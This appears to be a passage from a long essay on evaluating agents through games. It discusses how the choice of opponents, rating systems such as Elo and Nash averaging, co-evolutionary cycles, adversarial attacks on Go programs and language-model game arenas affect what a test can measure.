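Strategies of this kind need no model of the opponent. Weintraub and colleagues explain that such strategies aim to guarantee a result whatever the other side does. A driver with such a guarantee doesn't need to work out whether the pedestrian is clever, frightened or moving at random. Predicting a weak pedestrian's mistakes might shorten the chase, but it can't improve the driver's score if the test records only who won. Weintraub and colleagues also point out that if the tester fixes the pedestrian's behaviour in advance and the driver knows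 it, the driver's task becomes an ordinary optimisation problem with one decision-maker.

### Hidden positions and random play

In another of Isaacs's problems, the princess and monster game, neither player can see the other. A monster searches for a princess in a dark room whose shape they both know. The monster moves at a known speed, and the princess can move as she likes. The game ends when they come within a short distance of each other. The monster wants this to happen as soon as possible, and the princess wants to delay it.

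A fixed plan would be a weakness for either player. If the princess always hid in the same place, a monster that knew her habit would go straight there. If the monster always searched the room in the same order, she could move into a part it had just left. *Problems of search and pursuit of unmanned aerial vehicles* (2023) credits Zelikin and Alpern with work on the game on a circle and Gal with the solution for a rectangular area. In Gal's solution, the princess goes to a random place, stays there for a while, and then moves to another random place. The monster divides the room into narrow strips and repeatedly picks one at random to search.

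Results will therefore vary from game to game even when both players are perfect. The princess may last a long time in one game and be caught early in the next using the same strategy. Averaging over many games cancels out the luck, so all perfect players in the same role get the same score. The randomness makes a single game a less reliable measurement without making it a better test of social skill. To play Gal's strategy, the princess needs random numbers and a clock, but no beliefs about what the monster is thinking.

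The result can be certain even when information is hidden. *Finding a princess in a palace* (2012) analyses a puzzle in which a princess moves to an adjacent room every night and a prince, who never knows where she is, may look in one room each day. If there are three rooms in a row, he can find her by looking in the middle room on two consecutive days. If she isn't there on the first day, she must be in an end room and has to move to the middle that night. The prince has a guaranteed plan for some palaces, but in others the princess can avoid him forever.

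Matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, can reveal social skill only if some players are predictable. A program that chooses heads or tails at random has the same expected score against every opponent, however intelligent, and Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo see this as a problem for the game's validity. Yet in a 2011 tournament between programs, the only ones that did better than chance were those that could detect patterns in their opponents' choices. They could do this because some opponents were not choosing randomly. If every opponent had chosen at random, there would have been no patterns to find, and even the best pattern-finder would have had the same expected score as a random program.

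## Opponents that are too weak, too strong or well matched

According to the 2014 analysis, a game such as Pac-Man can test lower levels of social intelligence, but only if the tester chooses the other agents well. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, point out that adding agents to an environment does not make it social. If the other agents are as unresponsive as stones, the evaluated agent is only moving among obstacles. The paper also mentions bacteria and sea sponges. A program could do well among these without anything we would call social intelligence.

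The other players must be more intelligent than inert objects, but how much more is less obvious. In *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues describe social intelligence as the ability to perform well among agents of similar intelligence, which suggests that weak opponents are no use for measuring it. The 2012 experiments led to a different suggestion.

### Six agents in nine cells

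Insa-Cabrera and colleagues added more agents to an intelligence test for single agents. Each environment has nine cells joined by randomly chosen one-way moves, and every cell can be reached from every other. Two special agents, Good and Evil, move in a repeating pattern. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits, and Evil leaves negative ones. An agent that enters a cell takes the reward there, and untaken rewards lose half their value at each step. Scores lie between −1 and 1, and an agent that moves at random averages 0 when tested on its own.

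Six agents took the test in 100 such environments:

- The oracle knows where Good will go next and moves there if it can.
- The trivial follower moves to Good's cell if Good is next to it, and otherwise moves at random while trying to avoid Evil.
- The random agent picks any available move.
- Q-learning, SARSA and QV-learning are three standard reinforcement learning algorithms. They start with no knowledge and learn from rewards which move is best in each situation.

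In the competitive version, agents that share a cell split its reward. In the cooperative version, every agent receives the average of all agents' rewards. In a third version, two teams compete with each other, and the members of each team share rewards.

| Who takes part | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone | 10,000 | Oracle best, follower slightly above 0.5, random agent 0, learners slowly approaching the follower |
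| All six, competing | 10,000 | Oracle and follower lower than when alone, learners no better than the random agent |
| Three learners and the random agent, competing | 10,000 | All three learners below 0.02 |
| Three learners, competing | 100,000 | Q-learning and SARSA close to 0.2, QV-learning around 0.1 |
| All six, cooperating | 10,000 | Learners do as badly as in competition |
| Three learners and the random agent, cooperating | 10,000 | Lower average than in competition |
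| Three learners, cooperating | 100,000 | Slightly better than in competition, with SARSA gaining most |
| Two Q-learning agents against two SARSA agents | 100,000 | Teams about equal, with one member of a team around 0.13 and the other near 0 |

Strong competition does not explain the learners' collapse, because they did almost as badly when the oracle and the follower were gone and the only other agent moved at random. Splitting the rewards does not explain it either. Without the random agent, the three learners' scores add up to about 0.5, roughly what the follower earns alone, but with it the total falls below 0.06.

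The cooperative scores are also low because a learner that receives the average of everybody's rewards cannot easily tell whether its own move was good, since the others' moves affect the average too. The gap between teammates in the last row is harder to interpret because the experimenters always plotted the better teammate's result first, which would produce some gap even if the two were equally good.

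### What the random agent changed

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that even unintelligent agents make an environment much harder, so less intelligent opponents might be enough to evaluate social intelligence. They also guessed that people would cope with the extra agents while the learning programs would do very badly. That would matter because people had scored about the same as fairly simple programs in earlier tests without other agents.

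The paper itself names the main difficulty with this inference. The three learners keep a table with an entry for every situation they can meet, and each additional agent makes the table longer. Counting only the positions of the agents, one learner with Good and Evil can meet up to 9 × 9 × 8 = 648 situations, since Good and Evil never share a cell. Every further agent multiplies the number by nine:

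| Agents besides Good and Evil | Possible arrangements |
|---|---|
| 1 | 648 |
| 3 | 52,488 |
| 4 | 472,392 |
| 6 | 38,263,752 |

In 10,000 steps, a learner in a group of four can visit about 2% of the arrangements. In 100,000 steps, a learner in a group of three can visit each one nearly twice on average. These are upper limits, because Good and Evil follow patterns and do not reach every arrangement, but they show why the learners did not know what to do.

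A leaf blowing from cell to cell and removing rewards would lengthen the tables just as much as the random agent did. The random agent has no plan to discover, so a learner could not have done better by predicting it. The learners lacked the ability to ignore irrelevant detail, which is as useful to a robot in a cluttered room as it is among other agents. The drop in scores is therefore largely what Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance.

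It is also unclear what caused the recovery, because the experimenters removed the random agent and made the run ten times longer at the same time. They had also tuned the learners' settings on the single-agent version, so the settings may not have suited play with other agents. The experiments show that adding weak agents can lower scores a great deal, but not that weak agents can test social intelligence. Rock-paper-scissors provides better evidence for that.

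### How much one match can tell

One reason to prefer opponents of similar strength is statistical. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues remark in a footnote that good sports tournaments are largely designed to yield nearly as much information as possible, which requires suitable opponents and teammates. A simple model quantifies this.

Suppose that the chance of winning a match depends only on the gap g between the two players' skills, through the logistic function:

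p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

Suppose that equal players each win half the time, and that each point of difference in skill multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by about 2.7. Suppose also that there are no draws, that matches are independent and that the tester knows the opponent's skill. The tester then estimates the evaluated agent's skill from its number of wins in n matches.

If a player has a chance p of winning each of n matches, luck gives the observed proportion of wins a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Under the logistic function, a small change in skill changes p at a rate of p(1 − p) per point. Dividing the standard error by this rate gives the standard error of the skill estimate, 1/√(n·p(1 − p)). Each match therefore contributes p(1 − p) of information, and a standard error of 0.1 requires 100/(p(1 − p)) matches.

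| Skill gap | Stronger player's chance of winning | Information per match | Matches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | about 510 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.045 | about 2,200 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | about 40,500 |

The number of matches needed rises so steeply because the precision of the estimate depends on how many upsets occur. At a gap of 6, the weaker player wins about one match in 400, and the other matches add little information. The 2,200 matches at gap 3 and the 40,500 at gap 6 each include about 100 upsets. The same is true whichever player is stronger, so an opponent that is far too weak wastes as many matches as one that is too strong by the same gap.

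Opponents need only be roughly as skilled as the player being tested. An opponent one point stronger or weaker wins or loses nearly three matches in four, but testing against it takes only about a quarter more matches than testing against an equal. A tester who slightly misjudges the opponents can choose better-matched ones as results come in.

### A mismatch and an exhausted game

In a mismatch, such as a gap of 6, skill still affects the result. A slightly better player wins slightly more often, and enough matches will reveal the difference. In an exhausted game, differences in skill among the agents under test no longer affect the result, so further matches add no information. For example, if three hunters always catch the prey being evaluated, a tester learns no more about how well it evades from 40,500 captures than from one.

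The logistic model assumes that more skill always brings a better chance of winning, so it cannot represent an exhausted game. Its formula for the information in a match, p(1 − p), can be badly misleading for such a game. If two players decide every match by tossing a fair coin, each wins half the time and p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of 0.25, yet the results contain no information about either player. In general, the information in a match is the square of the change in winning chance per point of skill, divided by p(1 − p). For the coin-tossers, that change is zero, so the information is zero.

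A list of results may not show whether the players are mismatched or the game is exhausted. A player with an advantage of 6 points wins 1,000 matches in a row about one time in twelve, and that record looks the same as one from a game its opponent could never win. The tester can fix a mismatch with more matches or a more evenly matched opponent, but an exhausted game requires different players or different rules.

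Whether a game is exhausted depends on the players. When the prey is the agent being evaluated, the 2014 game is exhausted if all three predators are perfect, but not if some of them make mistakes. Imperfect opponents can therefore be more useful than perfect ones, even for testing strong agents.

### The rock-paper-scissors competition

Rock-paper-scissors is a clear example of this, because perfect play is as simple as in matching pennies. The player picks one of the three moves at random, each with equal probability. Everyone breaks even on average against such a player, so if every opponent plays this way, the game does not measure differences in skill at any level.

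In 1999 the computer scientist Darse Billings organised a competition for programs that play rock-paper-scissors, also called RoShamBo. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, and the programs remembered the moves within a match but did not know whom they were playing. In an online discussion, Billings refused to accept a program that chose its moves at random. He added that nobody should want to enter one, because it could not take advantage of weaker programs and so was sure to finish in the middle (Billings 1999, *RoShamBo Programming Competition*).

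Billings distinguished optimal play, which avoids losing, from maximal play, which must take risks to exploit the opponent's weaknesses. For example, a program that plays paper because it expects rock becomes predictable itself. To reward maximal play, Billings added weak programs to the field and told the entrants in advance. In a later article on the competition, Billings (2000) called using an opponent's patterns in this way an easily understood form of opponent modelling.

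Some readers of the discussion objected that the choice of weak programs would decide the winner. Billings replied that the strongest programs were objectively stronger and that the exact set of opponents would make little difference. David desJardins, one of the sceptics, asked why the competition then needed weak programs to exploit.

The results of two competitions give each side some support. Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder won the first and came third in the second, which Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg won, according to the ICGA, the international association for computer games. A program that stays near the top against a new set of opponents is probably not there by luck. But the ranking depends on some opponents being predictable. Another participant, Andrew Prock, noted that a sensible program would exploit its opponent while winning and otherwise switch to random moves, and that the results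 would be dull if every entry did this.

Tim Dierks submitted a program called Nostradamus that won every round against the random player by working out the state of the computer's random number generator. Billings congratulated Dierks but kept the program out of the official event. A supposedly perfect opponent leaves no room for skill only if its moves really are unpredictable.

### Forty-three programs as a benchmark

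*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) turned the old programs into a fixed population for testing new agents. The population contains 25 entries and 18 of the simple programs that Billings supplied. An agent's population return is its average result per match, counting 1 for each round won and −1 for each round lost. Its exploitability within the population is the result of the program that does best against it. The aggregate score is the return minus the exploitability.

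Greenberg has the highest return, 288, and loses to its worst opponent by fewer than 4 points. The random player's return is about 0, but it is very hard to exploit, so its aggregate score ranks it 17th of 43. The program Halbot is fourth by return but only 15th by aggregate score, because one opponent beats it by 176. Five programs do worse than Greenberg against every opponent, while each of the other 37 does at least as well as Greenberg against at least one. Billings's objective hierarchy therefore holds on average over a varied field of opponents, but not for every possible field.

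The clearest evidence on the choice of opponents comes from a language model that plays without any special training. Given the moves so far, the model predicts the opponent's next move, and the agent plays whatever beats it. Lanctot and colleagues tried four sizes of the Chinchilla model, from 400 million to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The table shows the points won per 1,000-round match against five of the programs:

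| Opponent | 400M | 1B | 7B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays rock | 998 | 998 | 996 | 994 |
| Plays scissors 60% of the time, rock and paper 20% each | 372 | 364 | 371 | 344 |
| Beats the opponent's most frequent move | 598 | 774 | 871 | 919 |
| Greenberg | −306 | −121 | −109 | −40 |
| Plays at random | 1 | 3 | 6 | −4 |

The first two opponents are too weak to separate the models. All four sizes reach the maximum score against the program that always plays rock. Against the program that favours scissors, the highest possible average is 400 points, from playing rock every time, which wins 60% of the rounds and loses 20%. The smallest model comes closer to that than the largest. The random player is too strong to separate the models, because no strategy can beat it on average. Against Greenberg, a very strong but imperfect program, their scores span 266 points.

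Greenberg would still be a poor test on its own, because a random player would average about 0 against it and so outscore all four models. A strong opponent partly rewards players just for being hard to predict. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which the opponent knows the probability the model gives to each move. No player can do better than choose at random, so the test measures only how unpredictable a model is. In some rounds, models with additional training to make them helpful and safe became more predictable than the models without it ever did. In contrast, models that predict better can score higher against a program that beats the most frequent move.

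The benchmark therefore needs both kinds of opponent, as Billings's competition did. It also matters whether the agent has trained against them. When Lanctot and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent against the whole population, it reached a return of about 220, but an agent trained against 33 programs and tested on the other ten reached only 120 to 130. Much of the higher score came from knowledge of particular opponents, but a good part of the skill carried over to new ones.

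It is unclear how social that skill is. Jason Hutchens, whose program came third in the first competition, pointed out in the 1999 discussion that a good prediction engine could equally be used for data compression or weather forecasting. Iocaine Powder goes a little further than forecasting, because a player facing opponents this strong has to allow for being predicted and a weather forecaster does not. The program makes several predictions of the opponent's move and, for each, works out what to play if the opponent has predicted its reply, and so on for a few levels. It then plays whichever strategy would have worked best so far.

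### Newer language models

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the language model test with Gemma 3, an openly available family. The largest version, with 27 billion parameters, had a return of 193 and an aggregate score of 126, somewhat below the old 70-billion-parameter model's 201 and 155. The program that favours scissors had not separated the Chinchilla models, but it did separate these. The smallest won 197 points against it, and the two largest won more than 390 each. Greenberg separated them much less than before, with results between −84 and −29, and the smallest model did better than the next size up. How well an opponent separates models may therefore depend on the model family.

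Hennes and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write complete programs for the game. In each of 20 rounds, the model wrote a program to beat an equilibrium mixture of the programs in a pool, and the system then added the new program to the pool. The best program had a return of 238, between second and third place among the original 43. It combined 32 predictors with a part that guessed how the opponent was predicting its moves. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the model had probably seen strategies for such a well-known game in training, so some of its success may come from earlier programmers' ideas.

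The opponents a program is developed against also affect what it can do. One version of the method used a powerful evolutionary search and had the lowest exploitability of the variants, about 25, but its return was only 50. A simpler version had an exploitability of about 38 and a return of 160. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak strategies drop out of the equilibrium mixture as the pool improves, so the search concentrates on resisting strong ones. A tester who used only strong opponents would miss what such a program had failed to learn, because the failure shows up in games against weak players.

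Some experiments set the opponent's difficulty directly. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), people and language models play 40 rounds against an algorithm whose depth of reasoning about the other player is fixed at one of three levels. People face all three levels, and each language model faces one.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four language models in 300-round games against 15 programs of graded complexity. The simpler programs follow a rule, such as beating the opponent's previous move, 90% of the time. Both people and models won far more often than chance against the simplest of these. Against the second and third most complex programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 did clearly better than people. People and GPT OSS 120B, a smaller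 open model, stayed near chance. Against the most complex program, all the players were near chance.

The three stronger models differed from people mainly in finding the patterns sooner. People eventually won at a similar rate, so the average win rates would have been closer in a longer game, and a much shorter game might have hidden the difference. The number of rounds can thus make the same opponent easier or harder.

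The players in the study scored near chance against the most complex program, as they would against a random opponent, but for a different reason. The program follows a rule nine times out of ten, so a player that found the rule could win most of the rounds. The program was a poor match for these players, but a better player would score well above them against it, and would score near chance against a truly random opponent.

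## When both sides improve: arms races, ratings and cycles

The 43 rock-paper-scissors programs are a fixed population. When the evaluated agents play one another instead, their opponents improve too, so the same score can reflect different levels of skill at different times. Researchers who evolved pursuers and evaders together in the 1990s ran into this problem and found partial solutions, some of which also apply to the rating lists developers now use to compare language models.

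### Pursuers and evaders that evolve together

In co-evolution, a computer keeps two populations of programs, such as pursuers and evaders. It tests the two populations against each other, copies the most successful programs from each with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. Biologists had suggested that predators and prey could push each other to ever greater ability through this kind of evolutionary arms race.

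In the mid-1990s, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller evolved the eyes and nervous systems of simulated animals that chased or evaded each other. The pursuers usually ended up with eyes at the front of the body, and the evaders with eyes facing sideways or backwards. Both became good at chasing and evading respectively, but Cliff and Miller described them as "rather specially adapted to their opponents' current counter-strategies".

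The win rate alone could not have told them this. Suppose that pursuers catch evaders in half of all chases, both in the first generation and in the hundredth. Both sides may have improved equally, neither may have changed, or both may have returned to strategies that earlier generations had abandoned. In 1995 Cliff and Miller proposed keeping the best individual of every generation and testing later ones against these ancestors:

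| What happened | Win rate against current opponents | Win rate against stored opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides improved | 50% | Higher the older the opponent |
| Neither side changed | 50% | 50% |
| Both sides returned to old strategies | 50% | Rises and falls with the opponent's generation |

For example, under the logistic model of skill, two evenly matched sides that each gain one point per generation keep winning half of their matches against each other, though each would win about 95% against opponents from three generations earlier.

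Nolfi and Floreano (1998), in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, used a similar test on two small wheeled robots in a square arena 47 cm across. The predator had a camera. The prey could move twice as fast but had only infrared sensors, which had a range of 3 or 4 cm and left blind spots behind the robot. A simple neural network connected each robot's sensors to its wheels. The predator scored 1 if it touched the prey within 50 seconds, and otherwise the prey scored 1.

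Each population had 100 members, and each member faced the best opponents of the ten previous generations. The 20 most successful members then produced five slightly mutated offspring each. Nolfi and Floreano ran this process ten times with simulated robots, for 100 generations each time. They then held a "Master Tournament", in which the best individual of each generation faced the best opponents of all 100 generations. On average over the ten runs, later generations did no better than early ones.

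Individual runs improved for a while, but then lost what they had gained. The predators alternated between chasing the prey and waiting for it to come close, while the prey alternated between keeping still near a wall and racing around the arena. Chasing works well against a prey that keeps still, but a racing prey outruns a chaser. A predator that waits can catch a racing prey as it comes past, but not one that keeps still, so chasing becomes worthwhile again. In the best run, the prey took up racing in generation 21, gave it up 15 generations later, and rediscovered it in generations 58 and 98.

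Nolfi and Floreano reduced this cycling by drawing opponents from all earlier generations, a method known as the Hall of Fame. A strategy that beat only the latest opponents could no longer spread. Performance in the Master Tournament rose steadily and came close to the maximum.

Giving the prey a wide-angle camera also helped, even with the original way of choosing opponents. Poor sensors had limited how much the prey could improve, so it could answer a better predator only by switching strategies. The camera let it refine its strategy instead, and both sides improved over many generations. The design of a role can thus limit how skilled an agent in that role becomes. Agents that train together under such a limit may cycle through the same strategies, and their scores against one another will not show that they have stopped improving.

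The experiments with the camera also showed that success against stored opponents from a robot's own history does not guarantee success against unfamiliar ones. Robots trained against the Hall of Fame improved more in the Master Tournament than those trained in the ordinary way. Yet when robots from the two groups met, the ordinary ones tended to win, although the results varied widely between runs.

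Players can improve even when their strategies cycle. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013) describes digital organisms that evolved as predators and prey. The prey tried a widening range of behaviours without steady escalation, and they became better at foraging, apparently by reusing parts of their methods for sensing and fleeing predators. A foraging test could detect this improvement even if the prey escaped no more often than before.

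### Elo ratings and three players in a cycle

Leaderboards for games often use Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo developed for chess. The predicted chance that player i beats player j depends only on the difference between their ratings, rᵢ and rⱼ:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)/400))

This is the logistic model on a different scale. A lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. After each game, a player's rating changes by K(S − p), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant, often 16 or 32. When K is 32, a player gains 16 points for beating an equal but only about 3 for beating someone rated 400 points lower.

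Elo ratings, like the win rates of co-evolving robots, can fail to show progress because they depend only on differences in skill between players. If all the players in a pool improve by the same amount, their ratings stay the same.

Elo also assumes that skill is transitive, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives a counterexample in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, each player wins half of its games, so all three get the same rating. Elo then predicts even odds for every match, although one player in each pair wins about 99% of the time. Playing more games would not help, because no set of three ratings can represent a cycle.

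Adding copies of one player makes the predictions worse. The table shows the Elo ratings, centred on zero, that best fit this example when every pair plays equally often and copies of C win half of their games against each other:

| Copies of C | Rating of A | Rating of B | Rating of each C | Predicted chance that B beats A | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | −90 | 90 | 0 | 74% | 1% |
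| 10 | −368 | 368 | 0 | 98.6% | 1% |

Adding copies of C raises B's rating, because B beats every copy, and lowers A's, because A loses to every copy. Neither A nor B has changed, and A still beats B almost every time. This can happen without cheating, since a developer that enters several closely related versions of a model adds near-copies to the pool.

Real programs can form cycles too. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at results among eight Go programs, most of them versions of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo. The version with only a value network, which estimates who is winning, beat the version with only a policy network, which suggests moves, in 70% of their games. The policy version always beat another program, Zen, but Zen beat the value version in 60% of their games. In two of these three pairings, the program with the lower Elo rating won more games.

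### Ratings that allow for cycles and copies

Balduzzi and colleagues extended Elo by giving each player two more numbers, x and y, for its position on a plane. The method adds xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ to the rating difference before converting the total to a probability. If three players are evenly spaced around a circle, this term favours each of them over the next, so the method can represent a cycle. For the Go programs, it picked the right favourite in all three pairings. However, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that adding copies of a player can still manipulate the method.

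Nash averaging, the other method in the 2018 paper, removes the effect of copies. It considers a game in which two people each choose an agent, or a random mix of agents, to try to beat the other's choice. At least one mix can't be beaten on average. If there are several, the method uses the most evenly spread one. An agent's score, or Nash average, is its average log-odds of winning against that mix. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning, so an even match counts as 0 and a 99% chance of winning as about 4.6.

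In the three-player cycle, the unbeatable mix uses each player a third of the time, and all three score 0. If somebody adds a copy of C, the two copies split C's third equally, and everyone still scores 0. A tester can therefore admit every agent, including weak ones and duplicates.

Under Nash averaging, weak agents don't distort the scores, because the unbeatable mix usually leaves them out. If one agent beats all the others, the mix consists of that agent alone, and everybody's score depends only on how they do against it. Billings's rock-paper-scissors competition instead rewarded programs for exploiting weak ones. If it had used Nash averaging, a random player would share first place, because no mix can beat a random player.

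Nash averages can also change abruptly. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are evenly matched. The method uses a mix of half A and half C, and all three players score 0. If A becomes even slightly better than C, the mix switches to A alone. B's score then drops from 0 to about −1.5, equivalent to winning 18% of the time, although B plays as before.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their Nash-based method is only as good as the data. It corrects for duplicate agents in the pool, but it cannot account for opponents that nobody has entered.

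### Spinning tops

A single rating may still work well for strong players if cycles are rare among them. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that this is the case in most games people play for enjoyment. If a game's strategies are stacked by overall strength, with the width at each height showing how much cycling there is, the shape resembles a spinning top. It is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything, wide in the middle because different styles counter one another, and narrow again near perfect play.

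"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that long cycles exist in many games. In Go, each player can place stones on its own half of the board in an order that encodes a number. The players can then use the two numbers to look up who should win, and the loser resigns. Strategies like this can produce any table of wins and losses, including a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The same method works even in noughts and crosses, where it can produce any table of 47 strategies. But these strategies are very odd, and nobody trying to win would use them.

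To find out where cycles occur among more ordinary strategies, Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 agents per game with standard search methods. Some agents searched further ahead than others, and some tried to lose. The researchers found an equilibrium mix of the agents, set aside those in it as the top cluster, and repeated this with the rest until none were left. A large cluster indicates many strategies of similar strength that counter one another.

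All the real-world games tested had the predicted shape. On a three-by-three Go board, for example, the clusters were largest at middling strength and shrank quickly towards both ends, though even the strongest cluster contained more than one style. In Blotto, where players secretly divide their forces between several battlefields, the clusters instead kept growing as strength increased, because stronger players have to randomise over more divisions.

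The shape also helps explain the Hall of Fame. In another experiment, Czarnecki and colleagues started with a pool of weak strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the current pool on average. Small pools cycled, but pools large enough to cover the competing styles almost always reached the strongest strategies. Self-play keeps only one strategy in the pool, so it is riskiest in the wide middle of the spinning top.

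If the spinning-top pattern holds, Elo ratings should become more trustworthy as players improve. But a narrow top may also mean that the strongest players differ little. In noughts and crosses, for example, perfect players never form a cycle because they always draw.

### The superhuman Go programs that lost

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether cycles are rare among programs that play Go far better than people do. They trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available program at the time, and let it use KataGo's network when planning its moves. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

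The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, and KataGo does not detect that the whole ring is in danger of capture. The adversary otherwise plays so poorly that it loses to amateurs. Human experts can learn and use the same trick.

KataGo therefore beats the amateur, the amateur beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. This is the cycle from the Elo table, with KataGo as A, the amateur as B and the adversary as C. If these three were the only players and each favourite won 99% of the time, they would all have the same rating. Adding a second copy of the adversary would put the amateur about 180 points above KataGo. Against a pool of ordinary opponents, KataGo would rightly get a far higher rating than the amateur, but nobody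 could have predicted its loss to the adversary from that rating.

Wang and colleagues point out that such a cycle conflicts with the expectation that games like Go become more transitive at high skill. The conflict may be smaller than it looks. Czarnecki and colleagues generated their board-game agents with general search methods, and none had trained to exploit a particular opponent. The narrow part of the spinning top also lies near perfect play, and a program can be much better than any human and still be far from perfect.

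Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of fixing the weakness in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the attack to its training games, which worked well against the original adversary. However, a new adversary beat a December 2023 version in 91% of games with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones. Another adversary used the ring attack to win 56% of games against a May 2024 version that searched 65,536 positions per move. Replacing KataGo's neural network with a different type did not remove the weakness either.

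The remaining defence was an arms race in which, for nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary and then trained an adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The final KataGo could beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds, and adversaries could beat earlier versions of KataGo. In a test against stored opponents, both sides would have shown the steady progress that Nolfi and Floreano had hoped for in their robots.

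Even so, the last adversary won 42% of its games against the final KataGo at 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary that had met none of the intermediate versions, with less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program. It won 81% of its games at a lower search setting. Almost all these adversaries used variants of the ring attack that are no harder for a human to answer than the original. After nine rounds, KataGo had learned to handle particular rings but not the general idea. Testing an agent against stored opponents can show that it has improved on its past versions, but finding weaknesses like this one requires training a new opponent against the finished agent.

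### How contests between language models choose opponents

In 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, launched Game Arena, where language models play one another, starting with chess. According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the launch event was an exhibition tournament, but the leaderboard comes from a separate contest in which every pair of models plays over a hundred matches.

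The all-play-all format takes many more contests than a knock-out. Reynolds's *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* compares ways of choosing opponents for evolving programs. With n players, pairing everyone with everyone takes (n² − n)/2 contests, while a knock-out takes n − 1. For ten models, that is 45 pairings against nine. At a hundred matches per pairing, all-play-all takes 4,500 matches, and an eleventh model adds another thousand.

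The result of an all-play-all contest does not depend on the draw, but the result of a knock-out can. If player A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, then whoever sits out the opening match of a knock-out will win it if the favourites win. For example, if C sits out, A beats B and then loses to C. An all-play-all contest would show the cycle in its match results, but a leaderboard with one Elo number per model would not.

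If organisers keep older models in the pool when new ones arrive, those models can serve the same purpose as Cliff and Miller's stored ancestors. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reports that the Gemini 3 models play chess much better than the Gemini 2.5 generation. Ratings can show this only if the two generations have played each other or have opponents in common. If organisers removed every old model whenever a new one arrived, the same range of ratings could describe beginners one year and experts the next.

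In February 2026, Game Arena added poker and Werewolf. It ranks chess by Elo but Werewolf by an "Equilibrium Rating". Equilibrium-based ratings are harder to define for games with more than two players, such as Werewolf. In a two-player zero-sum game, it makes no difference which equilibrium the tester uses, because they all guarantee a player the same worst-case expected result. With more players, the choice can matter. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* gives the example of driving, where keeping left and keeping right are both equilibria and there is no obvious reason to base an evaluation on one rather than the other.

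The same paper, by Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), shows that redundant data can distort language models' Elo ratings when users submit prompts and compare the models' answers. If many users send similar prompts, a model that is good at those prompts gains just as B did from copies of C. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the evaluation as a three-player game and develop ratings that resist this redundancy.

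More recent work also lets the ranking depend on the situation, so a model can be the best choice for one kind of prompt without being the best overall. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) compares such a method with methods that produce one global ranking and others that vary by context but assume transitivity. On a language model benchmark and a simulated driving task, the new method's evaluations were the hardest to exploit on average.

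### Do strong models still separate?

Kelly reports that in early 2026 Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf, although only Werewolf involves hidden information and conversation. If the rest of the two rankings also agreed closely, that would suggest that Werewolf mostly measures a general ability to reason about games. Agreement about two models from the same developer is only weak evidence for this.

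Poker contests have also produced large differences between models. *LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, January 2026) paired each of six models with every other for 1,000 hands of two-player Texas Hold'em, making 15 matches. GPT-5.2 came first, winning about 143 big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two bets players must make before seeing their cards. With the usual blinds, a player who folded every hand would lose 75 big blinds per 100 hands, so GPT-5.2's opponents lost almost twice as fast as if they had always folded. Luck may explain part of this, but the models were clearly far from a level at which skill no longer mattered.

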